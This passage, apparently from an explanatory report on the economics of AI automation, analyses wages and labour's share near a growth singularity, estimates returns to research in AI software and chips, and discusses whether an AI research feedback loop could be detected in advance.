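Trammell also disputes the low wage that Korinek and Suh calculate for a fully automated economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, labour enters the production function through the term 1/(HL). Present-day data determine only the size of the whole term, so it could equally be written as 2/(2HL). If machines then become perfect substitutes for people, the exponent on the expression in brackets changes from −1 to 1. The first version becomes HL and the second becomes 2 × 2HL, so the wage is H in one and 4H in the other. A fourfold difference would be enough to turn the fall from 2.8 times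 A to A into a rise. According to Trammell, Korinek agreed in discussion that nothing in particular justifies choosing the first version.

### Whose wages?

Most of these models have a single kind of worker, so the average wage is also everyone's wage. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can perform, machines overtake them one after another. Those already overtaken earn A, while the rest earn more. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, an ever smaller group earns ever higher wages and almost everyone else ends up at A. (Technology is constant in that version. If automated research made A infinite, even the lowest wage would diverge.)

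Average pay among people who still have jobs can also rise while total pay falls. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks that remains open to people as long as at least one core task requires a human. Near full automation, few such jobs are left, so total labour income can shrink even as the average income in them holds steady or rises. The identity at the start of this section still holds if L counts everyone who wants to work, but its wage is then an average that includes people who earn nothing.

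## Why can wages curve upward on a log scale while labour's share falls?

Korinek and Suh illustrate the effect of automated research on wages by charting a simulated economy as it approaches a type II singularity. The wage curve bends upward on a log scale, which means the growth rate of wages is rising. They add that "the log scale hides that the labor share of output is declining". This can look like a contradiction, because wages are growing ever faster while workers receive a shrinking share of output.

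Wages curve upward on a log scale when their growth rate rises, and labour's share falls when wages grow more slowly than output, so both can happen at once. For example, if wage growth rises from 20 to 40 per cent a year while output growth rises from 30 to 60, wages curve upward and labour's share falls the whole time.

The chart, captioned "Output and wage growth under technological progress", shows a simulation in which households choose how much to save and production follows a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, of which Cobb-Douglas is the special case with an elasticity of 1. Korinek and Suh cut the chart off at t = 10 and report that the singularity comes shortly afterwards. In discussing the chart, they don't give values for ε, φ or the speed of automation, or say how far labour's share falls.

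### Two comparisons from one identity

Since the wage equals labour's share times output per worker, taking logarithms gives a sum:

ln wage = ln (labour share) + ln (output per worker)

The slope of each logarithm over time is a growth rate, so:

wage growth = growth of the labour share + growth of output per worker

The labour share falls exactly when wages grow more slowly than output per worker. Whether the wage curve bends depends on how these growth rates change:

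change in wage growth = change in the share's growth + change in output growth

The curve bends upward when this sum is positive. A falling share has a negative growth rate, but that rate can be either rising or falling.

If labour's share shrinks by 5 per cent of itself every year, wage growth is always 5 percentage points below output growth. When output growth rises from 10 to 20 per cent, wage growth rises from 5 to 15 per cent. On a log scale, the wage curve is less steep than the output curve but bends upward by the same amount, so its curvature doesn't show that the share is falling. While output growth is rising, the wage curve bends downward only if the share's rate of decline rises faster than output growth does.

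The identity can also compare two economies. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use it to calculate how different amounts of automation would affect US wages by 2030. In their middle scenario, GDP is 8.3 per cent higher than without AI. Output per employed worker is up more, by about 9.2 per cent, because unemployment is also slightly higher. Labour's share is 56.1 per cent instead of 60. Multiplying 1.092 by 56.1/60 gives 1.021, which matches their 2.1 per cent gain in the average wage.

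### A worked example

Let the blow-up date be T = 10, with time in years, and let wages and output per worker follow these paths:

wage = (1 − t/10)^(−2)

output per worker = (1 − t/10)^(−3)

Both are indices that start at 1. If labour's share starts at 60 per cent, it follows the ratio of the two:

labour share = 60% × (1 − t/10)

| Year | Wage | Wage growth | Output per worker | Output growth | Labour share |
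|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 40% | 8 | 60% | 30% |
| 9 | 100 | 200% | 1,000 | 300% | 6% |
| 9.9 | 10,000 | 2,000% | 1,000,000 | 3,000% | 0.6% |

Wage growth is 2/(10 − t) and output growth is 3/(10 − t). Both rise without limit, but wage growth is always two thirds of output growth, so labour's share falls. It falls by 6 percentage points a year and reaches zero when wages become infinite. By year 9.9, output has grown a million-fold and labour's share is a hundredth of its original level, so wages are 10,000 times their original level.

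If wages grow as (T − t)^(−m) and output as (T − t)^(−n), the wage curve bends upward on a log scale for any positive m, and the labour share falls whenever n is larger than m. In one fully automated economy from the previous section (β = 1 and φ = 0), m is 1 and n is 3.

### Where the share is on a log chart

The labour share is the wage divided by output per worker. A log scale shows ratios as distances, so if a chart shows both in the same units, the labour share appears as the vertical gap between the two curves, with a wider gap meaning a smaller share.

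The gap is easy to overlook. Suppose the worked example is plotted on a chart 14 centimetres tall, with an axis from 1 to 10 million, so each power of ten takes up 2 centimetres. The gap is 4 millimetres in year 0 and 10 millimetres in year 5, when labour's share has halved. It reaches 24 millimetres in year 9 and 44 millimetres in year 9.9, but by year 9.9 the wage curve has climbed 8 centimetres and is almost vertical.

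People tend to judge the gap between two nearly vertical curves by the horizontal distance, which shrinks as these curves rise. Output per worker reaches 1,000 times the starting wage about ten months before wages do, but it reaches a million times the starting wage only about 40 days before wages do. The curves therefore seem to converge even as labour's share collapses.

A decline as large as those seen in real economies would be practically invisible at this scale. Autor and Kausik cite figures in which the US labour share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. (These levels are higher than in the series quoted earlier.) That fall would widen the gap on the 14-centimetre chart by 1.3 millimetres. If the chart shows only wages, there is no gap to measure.

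Coloured areas can make labour's share even harder to read from a log-scale chart. For their simulations without automated research, Korinek and Suh use a log axis and split output into a lower area for wages and an upper one for capital income. The heights of these areas would show the two shares on an ordinary axis that starts at zero, but a log axis has no zero, so the height of the lower area depends on where the axis starts.

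In the worked example, on a log axis that starts at 1, the wage area would fill 54 per cent of the height under the output curve in year 5, 62 per cent in year 9 and 64 per cent in year 9.9. Labour's area would grow relative to capital's even as labour's share of income fell from 30 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If the axis started at 0.1 instead, the wage area would shrink from 75 per cent of the height to 71 and then 69 per cent over the same years.

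### All four combinations are possible

The wage curve can bend either way whether labour's share is rising or falling. Each cell below gives growth rates at an earlier and a later date, with output measured per worker:

| | Labour share rises | Labour share falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Wage curve bends up** | wages 2% → 4%, output 1% → 3% | wages 2% → 4%, output 3% → 6% |
| **Wage curve bends down** | wages 4% → 2%, output 3% → 1% | wages 4% → 2%, output 5% → 3% |

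Korinek and colleagues find that, under the same assumptions about AI, labour's share can fall while the average wage ends up either above or below its path without AI, depending on how much the capital stock grows when the rent on capital rises. In their extreme scenario, machines do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the rent. Labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and the average wage ends up 9.7 per cent above its path without AI. If the capital stock grows by only 1 per cent instead, labour's share falls to 41 per cent and the average wage ends up 9.2 per cent below that path.

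Without AI, wages in this model grow by 1.67 per cent a year, which plots as a straight line on a log scale. With AI, the wage curve bends up from that line when capital is easy to add and down when capital is scarce.

The combinations with a rising labour share cannot last as long as those with a falling one. Labour's share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so if it starts at 60 per cent, wages can outgrow output by a factor of at most 1.67 in total. But the share can keep halving forever, so there is no limit to how far wages can fall behind output.

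### Why the share is constant in the model behind the proof

The proof of Korinek and Suh's Proposition 11 relies on a simpler economy in which automation stops just past the threshold. That economy is Cobb-Douglas with a fixed α, so labour's share of goods output is constant, and the wage and output curves bend upward in parallel on a log chart.

Tritsaris shows for a similar model that better technology multiplies the wage and output by the same factor, so labour's share doesn't change. Faster technological progress alone would therefore not make the share fall while wages rise. The decline that Korinek and Suh report must come from something that the simpler model leaves out. Either machines keep taking over tasks, or they substitute for people more easily than in the Cobb-Douglas case.

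The second explanation requires an elasticity above 1. If tasks are complements, accumulating machines raises labour's share. With ε = 0.5, the value that Korinek and Suh use for their other simulations, their production function implies:

labour income / capital income = ((1 − α)/α)² × K/L

Here α is the share of tasks that machines do. (It is no longer capital's share of income, as it was in the Cobb-Douglas case.) Those simulations start with α = 0.608 and 4.6 units of capital per worker. Holding technology constant:

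| Change from the start | Labour share | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 1 | 1 |
| Capital doubles | 79% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Capital doubles and α rises to 0.8 | 37% | 2.1 | 1.2 |

In the last row, output more than doubles but the wage rises by only about a fifth. If technology also improved, the improvement would multiply output and the wage by the same factor. Ever faster technological progress could then make the wage curve sharply upward while further automation kept lowering labour's share.

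Korinek and Suh generally assume that tasks are complements. If that also holds for their chart of automated research, the fall in labour's share must be due to continuing automation. Once machines can do every task, the share keeps falling as machines accumulate, because it equals L/(K + L).

If automation of goods production stopped permanently while tasks were still complements, labour's share would eventually rise. Suppose machines do all the research and φ is above zero, so that technology becomes infinite in finite time. Machines become abundant relative to people, and labour's share climbs towards 100 per cent. This economy has a type II singularity, and its wages curve upward on a log scale.

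The chart also goes beyond the proposition, which covers only a constant saving rate. The evidence for the chart's singularity is therefore the simulation, although the same feedback between capital and research drives the singularity in both cases.

### Charts that would show the share

The simplest remedy is to plot the labour share in its own panel, on a linear axis from 0 to 100 per cent. In the worked example, this gives a straight line from 60 per cent down to zero, which makes the fall easy to see. Autor and Kausik chart the US share from 1950 to 2019 directly, and Korinek and colleagues plot the labour share in a separate panel beside the average wage.

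The range of the axis also affects how large the fall in labour's share looks. The panel in Korinek and colleagues runs only from 45 to 60 per cent, so in the extreme scenario the line drops from the top of the panel to the bottom, although labour still receives 45 per cent of income. Close to a blow-up date, an axis from 0 to 100 per cent can instead hide a large proportional fall, because shares of 6 per cent and 0.6 per cent both look like nearly zero. A log axis for the share would place them a full power of ten apart.

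A single plot of the growth rates of wages and output per worker would show both facts. Wages curve upward on a log scale where the wage-growth line rises, and labour's share falls where that line is below the line for output per worker.

When a simulation has a known blow-up date, it also helps to plot the years left on a log-scale horizontal axis. The two curves in the worked example then become straight lines with slopes of 2 and 3, and the gap between them widens steadily instead of being hard to see between two near-vertical lines.

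The chart should also make clear whose wages it shows. In the extreme scenario, the average wage of people with jobs is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI, but unemployment is 11.9 per cent instead of 3.8. Total labour income is therefore only 0.5 per cent higher, while GDP is 32 per cent higher. A curve of average wages would bend visibly upward even though AI had barely raised total labour income.

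### Why an upward curve does not establish a type II singularity

Wages can curve upward on a log scale without a singularity. They do so in the extreme scenario, even though Korinek and colleagues note that their model cannot generate one. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Wage growth speeds up because machines take over existing work. A one-off rise in growth would also bend the curve upward.

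Even if wage growth rises for ever, the path may be type I. In the first row of the table that the previous section took from Trammell and Korinek, wages grow double-exponentially and labour's share goes to zero, yet output is finite at every date. To see how closely this can resemble a type II path, let output follow the two 100-year paths compared near the beginning. Suppose that ε is 2 and all progress improves machines, so that wages rise with the square root of output:

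| Year | Type I: wage | Type I: labour share | Type II: wage | Type II: labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 25% | 2 | 30% |
| 90 | 12.5 | 4.8% | 10 | 6% |
| 99 | 22.7 | 2.6% | 100 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 24.4 | 2.5% | no value | no value |

Both wage curves bend upward throughout, and labour's share falls in both economies. Only the type II economy reaches infinite output, in year 100. Yet in year 90 the type I economy looks closer to doing so, because it has the higher wage and the lower labour share.

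A curve that becomes vertical at a finite date would not settle the question either. In the earlier example of complementary tasks with ε = 0.8, output growth becomes infinite at T, but output and wages are both still finite then.

A type II singularity does not require wages to curve upward, because wages can stay flat if research improves only machines that can replace people at every task.

Korinek and Suh can place a singularity just after t = 10 because they know the equations that generate the path. A type I economy could produce the same wage curve up to the point where their chart ends.

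## How near are real economies to the condition?

If machines did all research but no more of production than they do today, the loop gain would depend on only two numbers:

γ = r / (1 − α)

The returns to research, r, are the percentage by which technology eventually rises when cumulative research effort rises by 1 per cent. In the ideas production function used so far, r = 1/(1 − φ), so the φ = −2 in several earlier examples gives r = 1/3.

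| r | γ if α = 1/3 | γ if α = 1/2 | γ if α = 0.8 | Blow-up requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | α above 0.67 |
| 3/5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3 | α above 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | any α above 0 |

These figures assume fully automated research. If machines did half of it, each γ would be half as large.

With α at its traditional value of one third, r has to exceed two thirds to meet the condition. The US labour share of 52.8 per cent would put α at 0.47, and an r of 3/5 would then give a γ of 1.14, just above the threshold of 1. That α is probably too high, because some of the income that doesn't go to workers is monopoly profit rather than a return on machines. But γ in the middle row of the table is close enough to 1 that such details can affect whether the condition is met.

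### Returns to research in the whole economy

When technology has grown steadily for a long time, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If technology improves by 1.5 per cent a year and research effort grows by 4.5 per cent, r is 1/3. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found roughly this value for the US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

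The estimate depends on how one counts research effort. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the most able people go into research first, so average ability falls as the profession expands. They estimate the size of this effect from the earnings of researchers and other workers. If falling ability took 2 percentage points off the 4.5 per cent growth in the example, effective research would grow by 2.5 per cent and r would be 3/5, the figure Trammell and Korinek take from this work. The adjusted figure suits automated research better, since an AI developer can run many copies of its best model instead of hiring weaker researchers.

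But both numbers describe people, and AI systems could face different returns. Trammell and Korinek mention a theory in which inventors combine existing ideas and new ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only a few at once. A large AI system might consider more.

More fundamentally, Bloom and colleagues can estimate only the ratio between how well research effort converts into progress and how quickly ideas get harder to find. A ratio of 1/3 could come from two large numbers or two very small ones. If both were close to zero, extra researchers would hardly speed up progress, and automating research would do little for a long time.

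The threshold also depends on the form of the production function. Trammell and Korinek use a version in which technology raises only the productivity of labour, and r must then exceed 1 if people still do production. If r is 1/3, automating research cannot even sustain exponential growth with a constant population. If the population grows, automating research raises long-run growth from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it.

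An economy below the threshold could still change a great deal. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, software as capable and efficient as the human brain would let the Nvidia chips of early 2026 run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total capacity has been doubling about every ten months. With an r of 1/3, a thousandfold rise in cumulative research effort would eventually make technology ten times as good. Growth would be very fast for a while and then fade.

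### Chips and software

The efficiency of computer chips has doubled about every 18 months, and Trammell and Korinek note that the research workforce behind this has grown only a fifth as quickly. That gives an r of about 5 if discoveries in other industries contributed nothing to chip efficiency. They surely contributed something, so this estimate is too high by an unknown amount.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from the same 5 and adjusts it by judgement. Counting only the human thinking that goes into chip research lowers it to 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which might double it to 6. Allowing for the easiest improvements running out brings it back to about 4.

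Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence for AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The computing power needed for a given level of performance has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has taken a little over a year to double, which gives an r above 1. But after allowing for the computing power that experiments need, they consider any value from 0.5 to 2 reasonable.

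Other estimates vary just as widely. The figures here for chess, linear programming and problem solvers come from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. Those for image recognition and language models come from a comparison in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 0.6 |
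| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.3 (0.7 to 2.1) |
| Language models | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.2) |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Semiconductors | 5 |

Much of the spread comes from how progress is measured. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly gains in AI training efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If the staff of AI laboratories grows 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumes, the lower estimate gives an r of about 0.5 and the higher about 2.7.

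The estimate of r also depends on which inputs are counted. If efficiency triples each year and staff is the only input, r is 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power used for experiments, assume that total research inputs triple each year, and get an r of exactly 1.

The historical r also may not hold if computing power stops growing. Many of the known software improvements help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough training compute to use it. In that case, software appears to progress rapidly while compute grows, but if compute stops growing, capabilities soon stagnate however good the algorithms become.

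### Why a high r in one sector is not enough

In the formula, 1 per cent more technology raises the output of the whole economy by 1 per cent. Better chips raise it far less, because the United States spends less than 2 per cent of its GDP on information-processing equipment. With a 2 per cent share of costs, chips that are twice as good raise output by only about 1.4 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake to put the semiconductor figure into the formula and conclude that γ is 7.5.

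If AI does the research, chips and software matter more because they determine how many researchers there are. A doubling of software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Trammell and Korinek say that growth could easily be explosive if research were automated and semiconductors were its only input. But research also needs inputs such as laboratories, materials and real-world data, and progress in these depends on industries where r may be much lower.

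How near an economy is to the condition therefore depends on the strength of all the loops connecting these sectors. In the network model by Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition in terms of a table that records how much 1 per cent more of each stock raises the yearly additions to every other stock. For the two stocks in the basic model, the table is:

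| 1 per cent more | raises new technology by | raises new capital by |
|---|---|---|
| technology | φ per cent | 1 per cent |
| capital | β per cent | α per cent |

If we start with a small gain in each stock and repeatedly apply the table to get a new pair of gains, each round eventually multiplies both gains by the same factor, called the dominant eigenvalue. Growth is explosive if this factor exceeds 1. In the half-automated economy from earlier (α = β = φ = 1/2), it is about 1.21. For these two stocks, the factor exceeds 1 exactly when γ does, so the network condition extends the loop gain to any number of sectors.

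### The six-year singularity

In a simulation with numbers taken from trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found a singularity within six years. The simulation combines full automation of software research with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors.

A rough calculation shows how so little automation outside software could matter. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the simulation.) Let r be 0.9 for software, 5 for chips and 1/3 for the rest of the economy, with α at one third. Call the number of human researchers that the world's computers could replace the AI workforce. If it grows by 1 per cent, three loops eventually enlarge it further:

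| Loop | Calculation | Further growth |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 0.9 × 100% automation | 0.9% |
| Better chips | 5 × 5% automation | 0.25% |
| Higher output pays for more chips | (1/3 × 5% automation) / (1 − 1/3) | 0.025% |
| Total | | 1.175% |

The software loop alone falls short of 1, so progress would slow down. The other two loops raise the total above 1, and almost all of their contribution comes from chips. But they determine whether there is an explosion only when r for software is within a limited range. If it is 0.5, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, the total is 0.775 and there is no explosion even with the other loops. If it is above 1, software is enough to cause an explosion without them.

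In this example the AI workforce grows explosively while output barely rises at first. If the workforce grew a million-fold, the research in the table would raise output by only about 41 per cent, even after the economy had fully adjusted. Output would rise more if AI also took over production tasks, which the example leaves out.

The date of the singularity depends heavily on the starting growth rate. By the earlier formula for T, a quantity with an exponent of 1.15 blows up after about six years if it starts by tripling each year, and after 333 years if it starts by growing 2 per cent a year. AI software has been improving at roughly the faster rate, and the economy has been growing at roughly the slower one. A simulation calibrated to AI progress can therefore reach a singularity within years even if its feedback only slightly outweighs diminishing returns.

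The six-year result assumes that software research becomes fully automated, that recent trends in AI are a good guide to returns after that, and that research keeps responding to effort in the same way while progress speeds up enormously. Weak links are a further obstacle, but Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

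Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the same method of adding up loops to form rough probabilities, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They give a 50 per cent chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration, 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and 90 per cent if robots also build the chips. They present these estimates as tentative. The estimates could all be too high if extra intelligence helps research less than expected, because that would weaken every loop.

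### How fast is fast enough?

Tadepalli gives a precise answer for AI research, in a model with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computers. Progress has two parts, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research a computer does on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

Neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow. AI technology becomes infinite in finite time only if both of these returns exceed 1:

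efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − ε) × growth of research effort)

The factor 1 − ε comes from the weak links, which limit research output even with unlimited computing power. Halving the share of tasks done by people lets them concentrate on half as many tasks, which raises this ceiling by a factor of 2^(1/(1−ε)). At Tadepalli's preferred ε of 0.61, that is nearly sixfold. In this model, people always do some of the research, but their share shrinks quickly enough to keep the ceiling from holding back growth.

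Efficiency is easier to estimate. Tadepalli combines four measures, chiefly the fall in the computing power that models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Together, they imply that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grows almost as fast, so estimated efficiency returns are 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so capability returns have to be estimated indirectly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. The distribution of task lengths in METR's test set suggests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the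 remaining human work. These figures give an estimate of 3.45 for capability returns.

That result may be less secure than it looks, because the 96 tasks behind the distribution may not resemble a real laboratory's work. The returns drop to about 1.4 with the lowest value Tadepalli considers for the distribution's shape. Setting ε to zero has nearly the same effect, and the two changes together reduce the returns to about 0.5.

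Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of draws, which is a more robust result. Knowing the true pace of efficiency gains would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. The model leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, both of which are possible obstacles.

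### How strong is the loop at present?

The estimates so far concern what would happen if AI did most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough, with people and AI systems working together. They multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which is r for AI software
- the gain in research effort from slightly more capable AI
- the gain in capability from more efficient software

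The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many tests into one score. With r at 1 and the third number at about 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least about 15 per cent.

The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is 9 per cent per point, compounded, so the loop gain is 0.56. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

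Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would put the loop gain at 0.28. But if r is 1.9, as estimated for language models, instead of the 1 they use, the threshold falls to 8 per cent a point, and the fourfold gain would just pass it. The gain from each point also seems to be rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over that period, but weak evidence about the next few years.

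A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model has two stages with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the cost of that stage to zero, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts of this kind, because AI is better at tasks where it can check the result quickly, such as speeding up a program, than at designing new kinds of model.

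They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve its own algorithms ever faster, and perhaps advance quickly in mathematics and programming too, while most of the economy changed slowly. Output would accelerate as well only if software improvements kept translating into broad capabilities, and a shortage of data about ordinary work could prevent that.

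The economic loop can run without much change in GDP, at least for a time. A single AI company can buy more chips with higher revenue, or with money from investors who hope for it. This is already happening, though it depends on customers and investors continuing to pay.

### Data in place of research

The model by Farboodi and colleagues has no research sector, so r plays no part. Instead, data from production improve the machines. If the capital stock is fixed, the share of tasks left to people declines slowly, as a power of time. If households can save and invest, output and consumption become infinite at a finite date.

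The reasoning is short. Once machines do nearly everything, output is about AK. More output means more data, so A rises with some power ω of output, and growth is at least:

Ẏ/Y ≥ s Y^ω − δ

Once the right-hand side is positive, growth speeds up as output rises, however small ω is. The blow-up can therefore still occur if data have steeply diminishing returns and tasks are complements. However, the proof assumes that data keep their value forever and that there is no fixed resource such as land.

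Farboodi and colleagues do not calibrate a date for the blow-up, which could be very late if ω is small. Ignoring depreciation, an economy that started at 2 per cent growth with ω at 0.1 would take 500 years to reach it. The theorem shows that the explosion can happen under weak conditions, but gives little indication of when.

The four models therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest, because different things become infinite in them:

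| Model | What diverges | Condition | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | technology across linked sectors, with output as part of the loop | technological and economic loops outweigh diminishing returns | singularity within six years |
| Tadepalli | AI technology, with computers and staff fixed | efficiency and capability returns both above 1 | 1.07 and 3.45; both hold in 49% of draws |
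| Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities, if acceleration continues; output only if broad capabilities keep up | 15% more research productivity per index point | about 9% |
| Farboodi and colleagues | output and consumption | data keep their value and capital accumulates | no calibrated date |

### The time each round takes

All four models treat at least part of the feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately began helping to produce the next. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can contribute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one round of this feedback the generation time, and proves that AI capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

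Suppose each generation of AI researchers works twice as fast as the one before. If the first round takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985. If no round can take less than three months, the path is the same for the first three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, so it grows 16-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

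Larger improvements per round cannot produce a type II singularity if each generation takes some minimum time, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the improvements keep getting bigger, but the path is then type I. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers can make the loop arbitrarily short, so he regards this kind of growth as the default form of an AI explosion. A continuous model that predicts a singularity in six years would then describe the early part of the path, until progress between generations becomes too large to treat as continuous.

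## Could data reveal such a path in advance?

In principle, one chart is enough. Divide 1 by the growth rate at each date and plot the result over time. If output grows as (T − t)^(−n), its growth rate is n/(T − t), so:

1 / growth rate = (T − t)/n

This is a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date T. On a double-exponential path, the inverse growth rate shrinks by a constant percentage each year and never reaches zero. Under steady growth it is flat. Here are the two 100-year paths from earlier, next to steady growth of 2 per cent:

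| Year | Steady growth | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| 50 | 50 | 18.4 | 25 |
| 90 | 50 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 99 | 50 | 6.9 | 0.5 |

The inverse growth rate is the time output would take to grow about 2.7-fold at its current pace. With perfect data, an economist in year 50 could extend the type II line to zero and find the blow-up date, year 100.

The inverse growth rate can reach zero while output stays finite. In the earlier example of complementary tasks with ε = 0.8, the growth rate becomes infinite at T but output does not, and the inverse growth rate falls to zero along a curve that steepens until it is vertical. Even in other cases, the plot of the inverse growth rate is a straight line only if α, β and φ stay constant. If automation is still advancing, the line bends downward, and a straight-line extrapolation gives too late a date.

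### Why noise hides the difference

If annual growth typically strays from its trend by 2 percentage points, a ten-year average has a typical error of about 0.6 points. With trend growth of 2 per cent, that error puts the estimated inverse growth rate anywhere from 38 to 73 years, which is too wide a range for fitting a line.

Growth on the type II path in the table rises from 2 to 4 per cent over the first 50 years. A double-exponential path with the same growth rates in years 0 and 50 stays within 0.2 percentage points of it between those years. If the two paths match in years 0 and 80, the largest gap is 1.7 points, and if they match in years 0 and 90, it is 5.6 points. So it would be hard to tell the paths apart from the data until the last 20 years or so, when growth is already around 10 per cent.

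A slower type II path is hard to distinguish even from steady growth. The half-automated economy from earlier, which starts at 2 per cent growth 350 years before its singularity, would be growing at only 2.33 per cent after 50 years.

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, call hyperbolic growth deceptive for this reason. Their example is a population that initially grows at 2 per cent a year and doubles its growth rate every time it doubles in size. It becomes infinite after 69.3 years but doubles only three times in the first 60.6. At that point, someone checking whether the doubling times keep halving would have only three to compare, with less than nine years left.

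### The hyperbola that stopped

World population once looked like a good case for this test. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without a singularity.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, list the years in which the population reached each billion. The inverse growth rates follow from those dates:

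| Period | World population | 1 / growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1804–1927 | 1 to 2 billion | 177 years |
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 billion | 81 |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 billion | 49 |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 billion | 58 |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 billion | 66 |

The first three values, plotted at the middle of each period, lie almost exactly on a straight line that reaches zero around 2005. An analyst in 1974 would have had 170 years of data that suggested a blow-up about 30 years away. But population growth had already peaked at 2.1 per cent a year, around 1970, and the inverse growth rate has risen since.

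Johansen and Sornette knew about the peak and interpreted the blow-up date as a change of regime, which they thought might already have begun. They put the date at 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy. When they fitted a simple hyperbolic formula without fixing the date in advance, they got 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for two US stock indices. They call direct fits to such short, noisy records "highly degenerate", because many different curves fit almost equally well. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC and got a median blow-up date of 2047.

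Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which covers a million years, offers a plausible cause for the pattern. More people produce more ideas, better technology raises output, and higher output supports more people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) attributes the end of the pattern to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer, because higher output no longer led to more people.

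Trammell and Korinek point out that Kremer's model has the same form as the model of automated production and research, with people in place of capital. Machines that do research could therefore restore this feedback loop. The historical record is some evidence that such a loop can drive accelerating growth for a very long time, but a singularity date projected from that record is only as reliable as the assumption that every link in the loop will hold.

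### How much warning would an ideal observer get?

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Xiaoyu Li and colleagues, October 2026) works out how early anyone could detect an explosion in AI capability. In its model, AI software improves through separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies capability by the same factor, and ideas come faster as capability rises because the software does the research.

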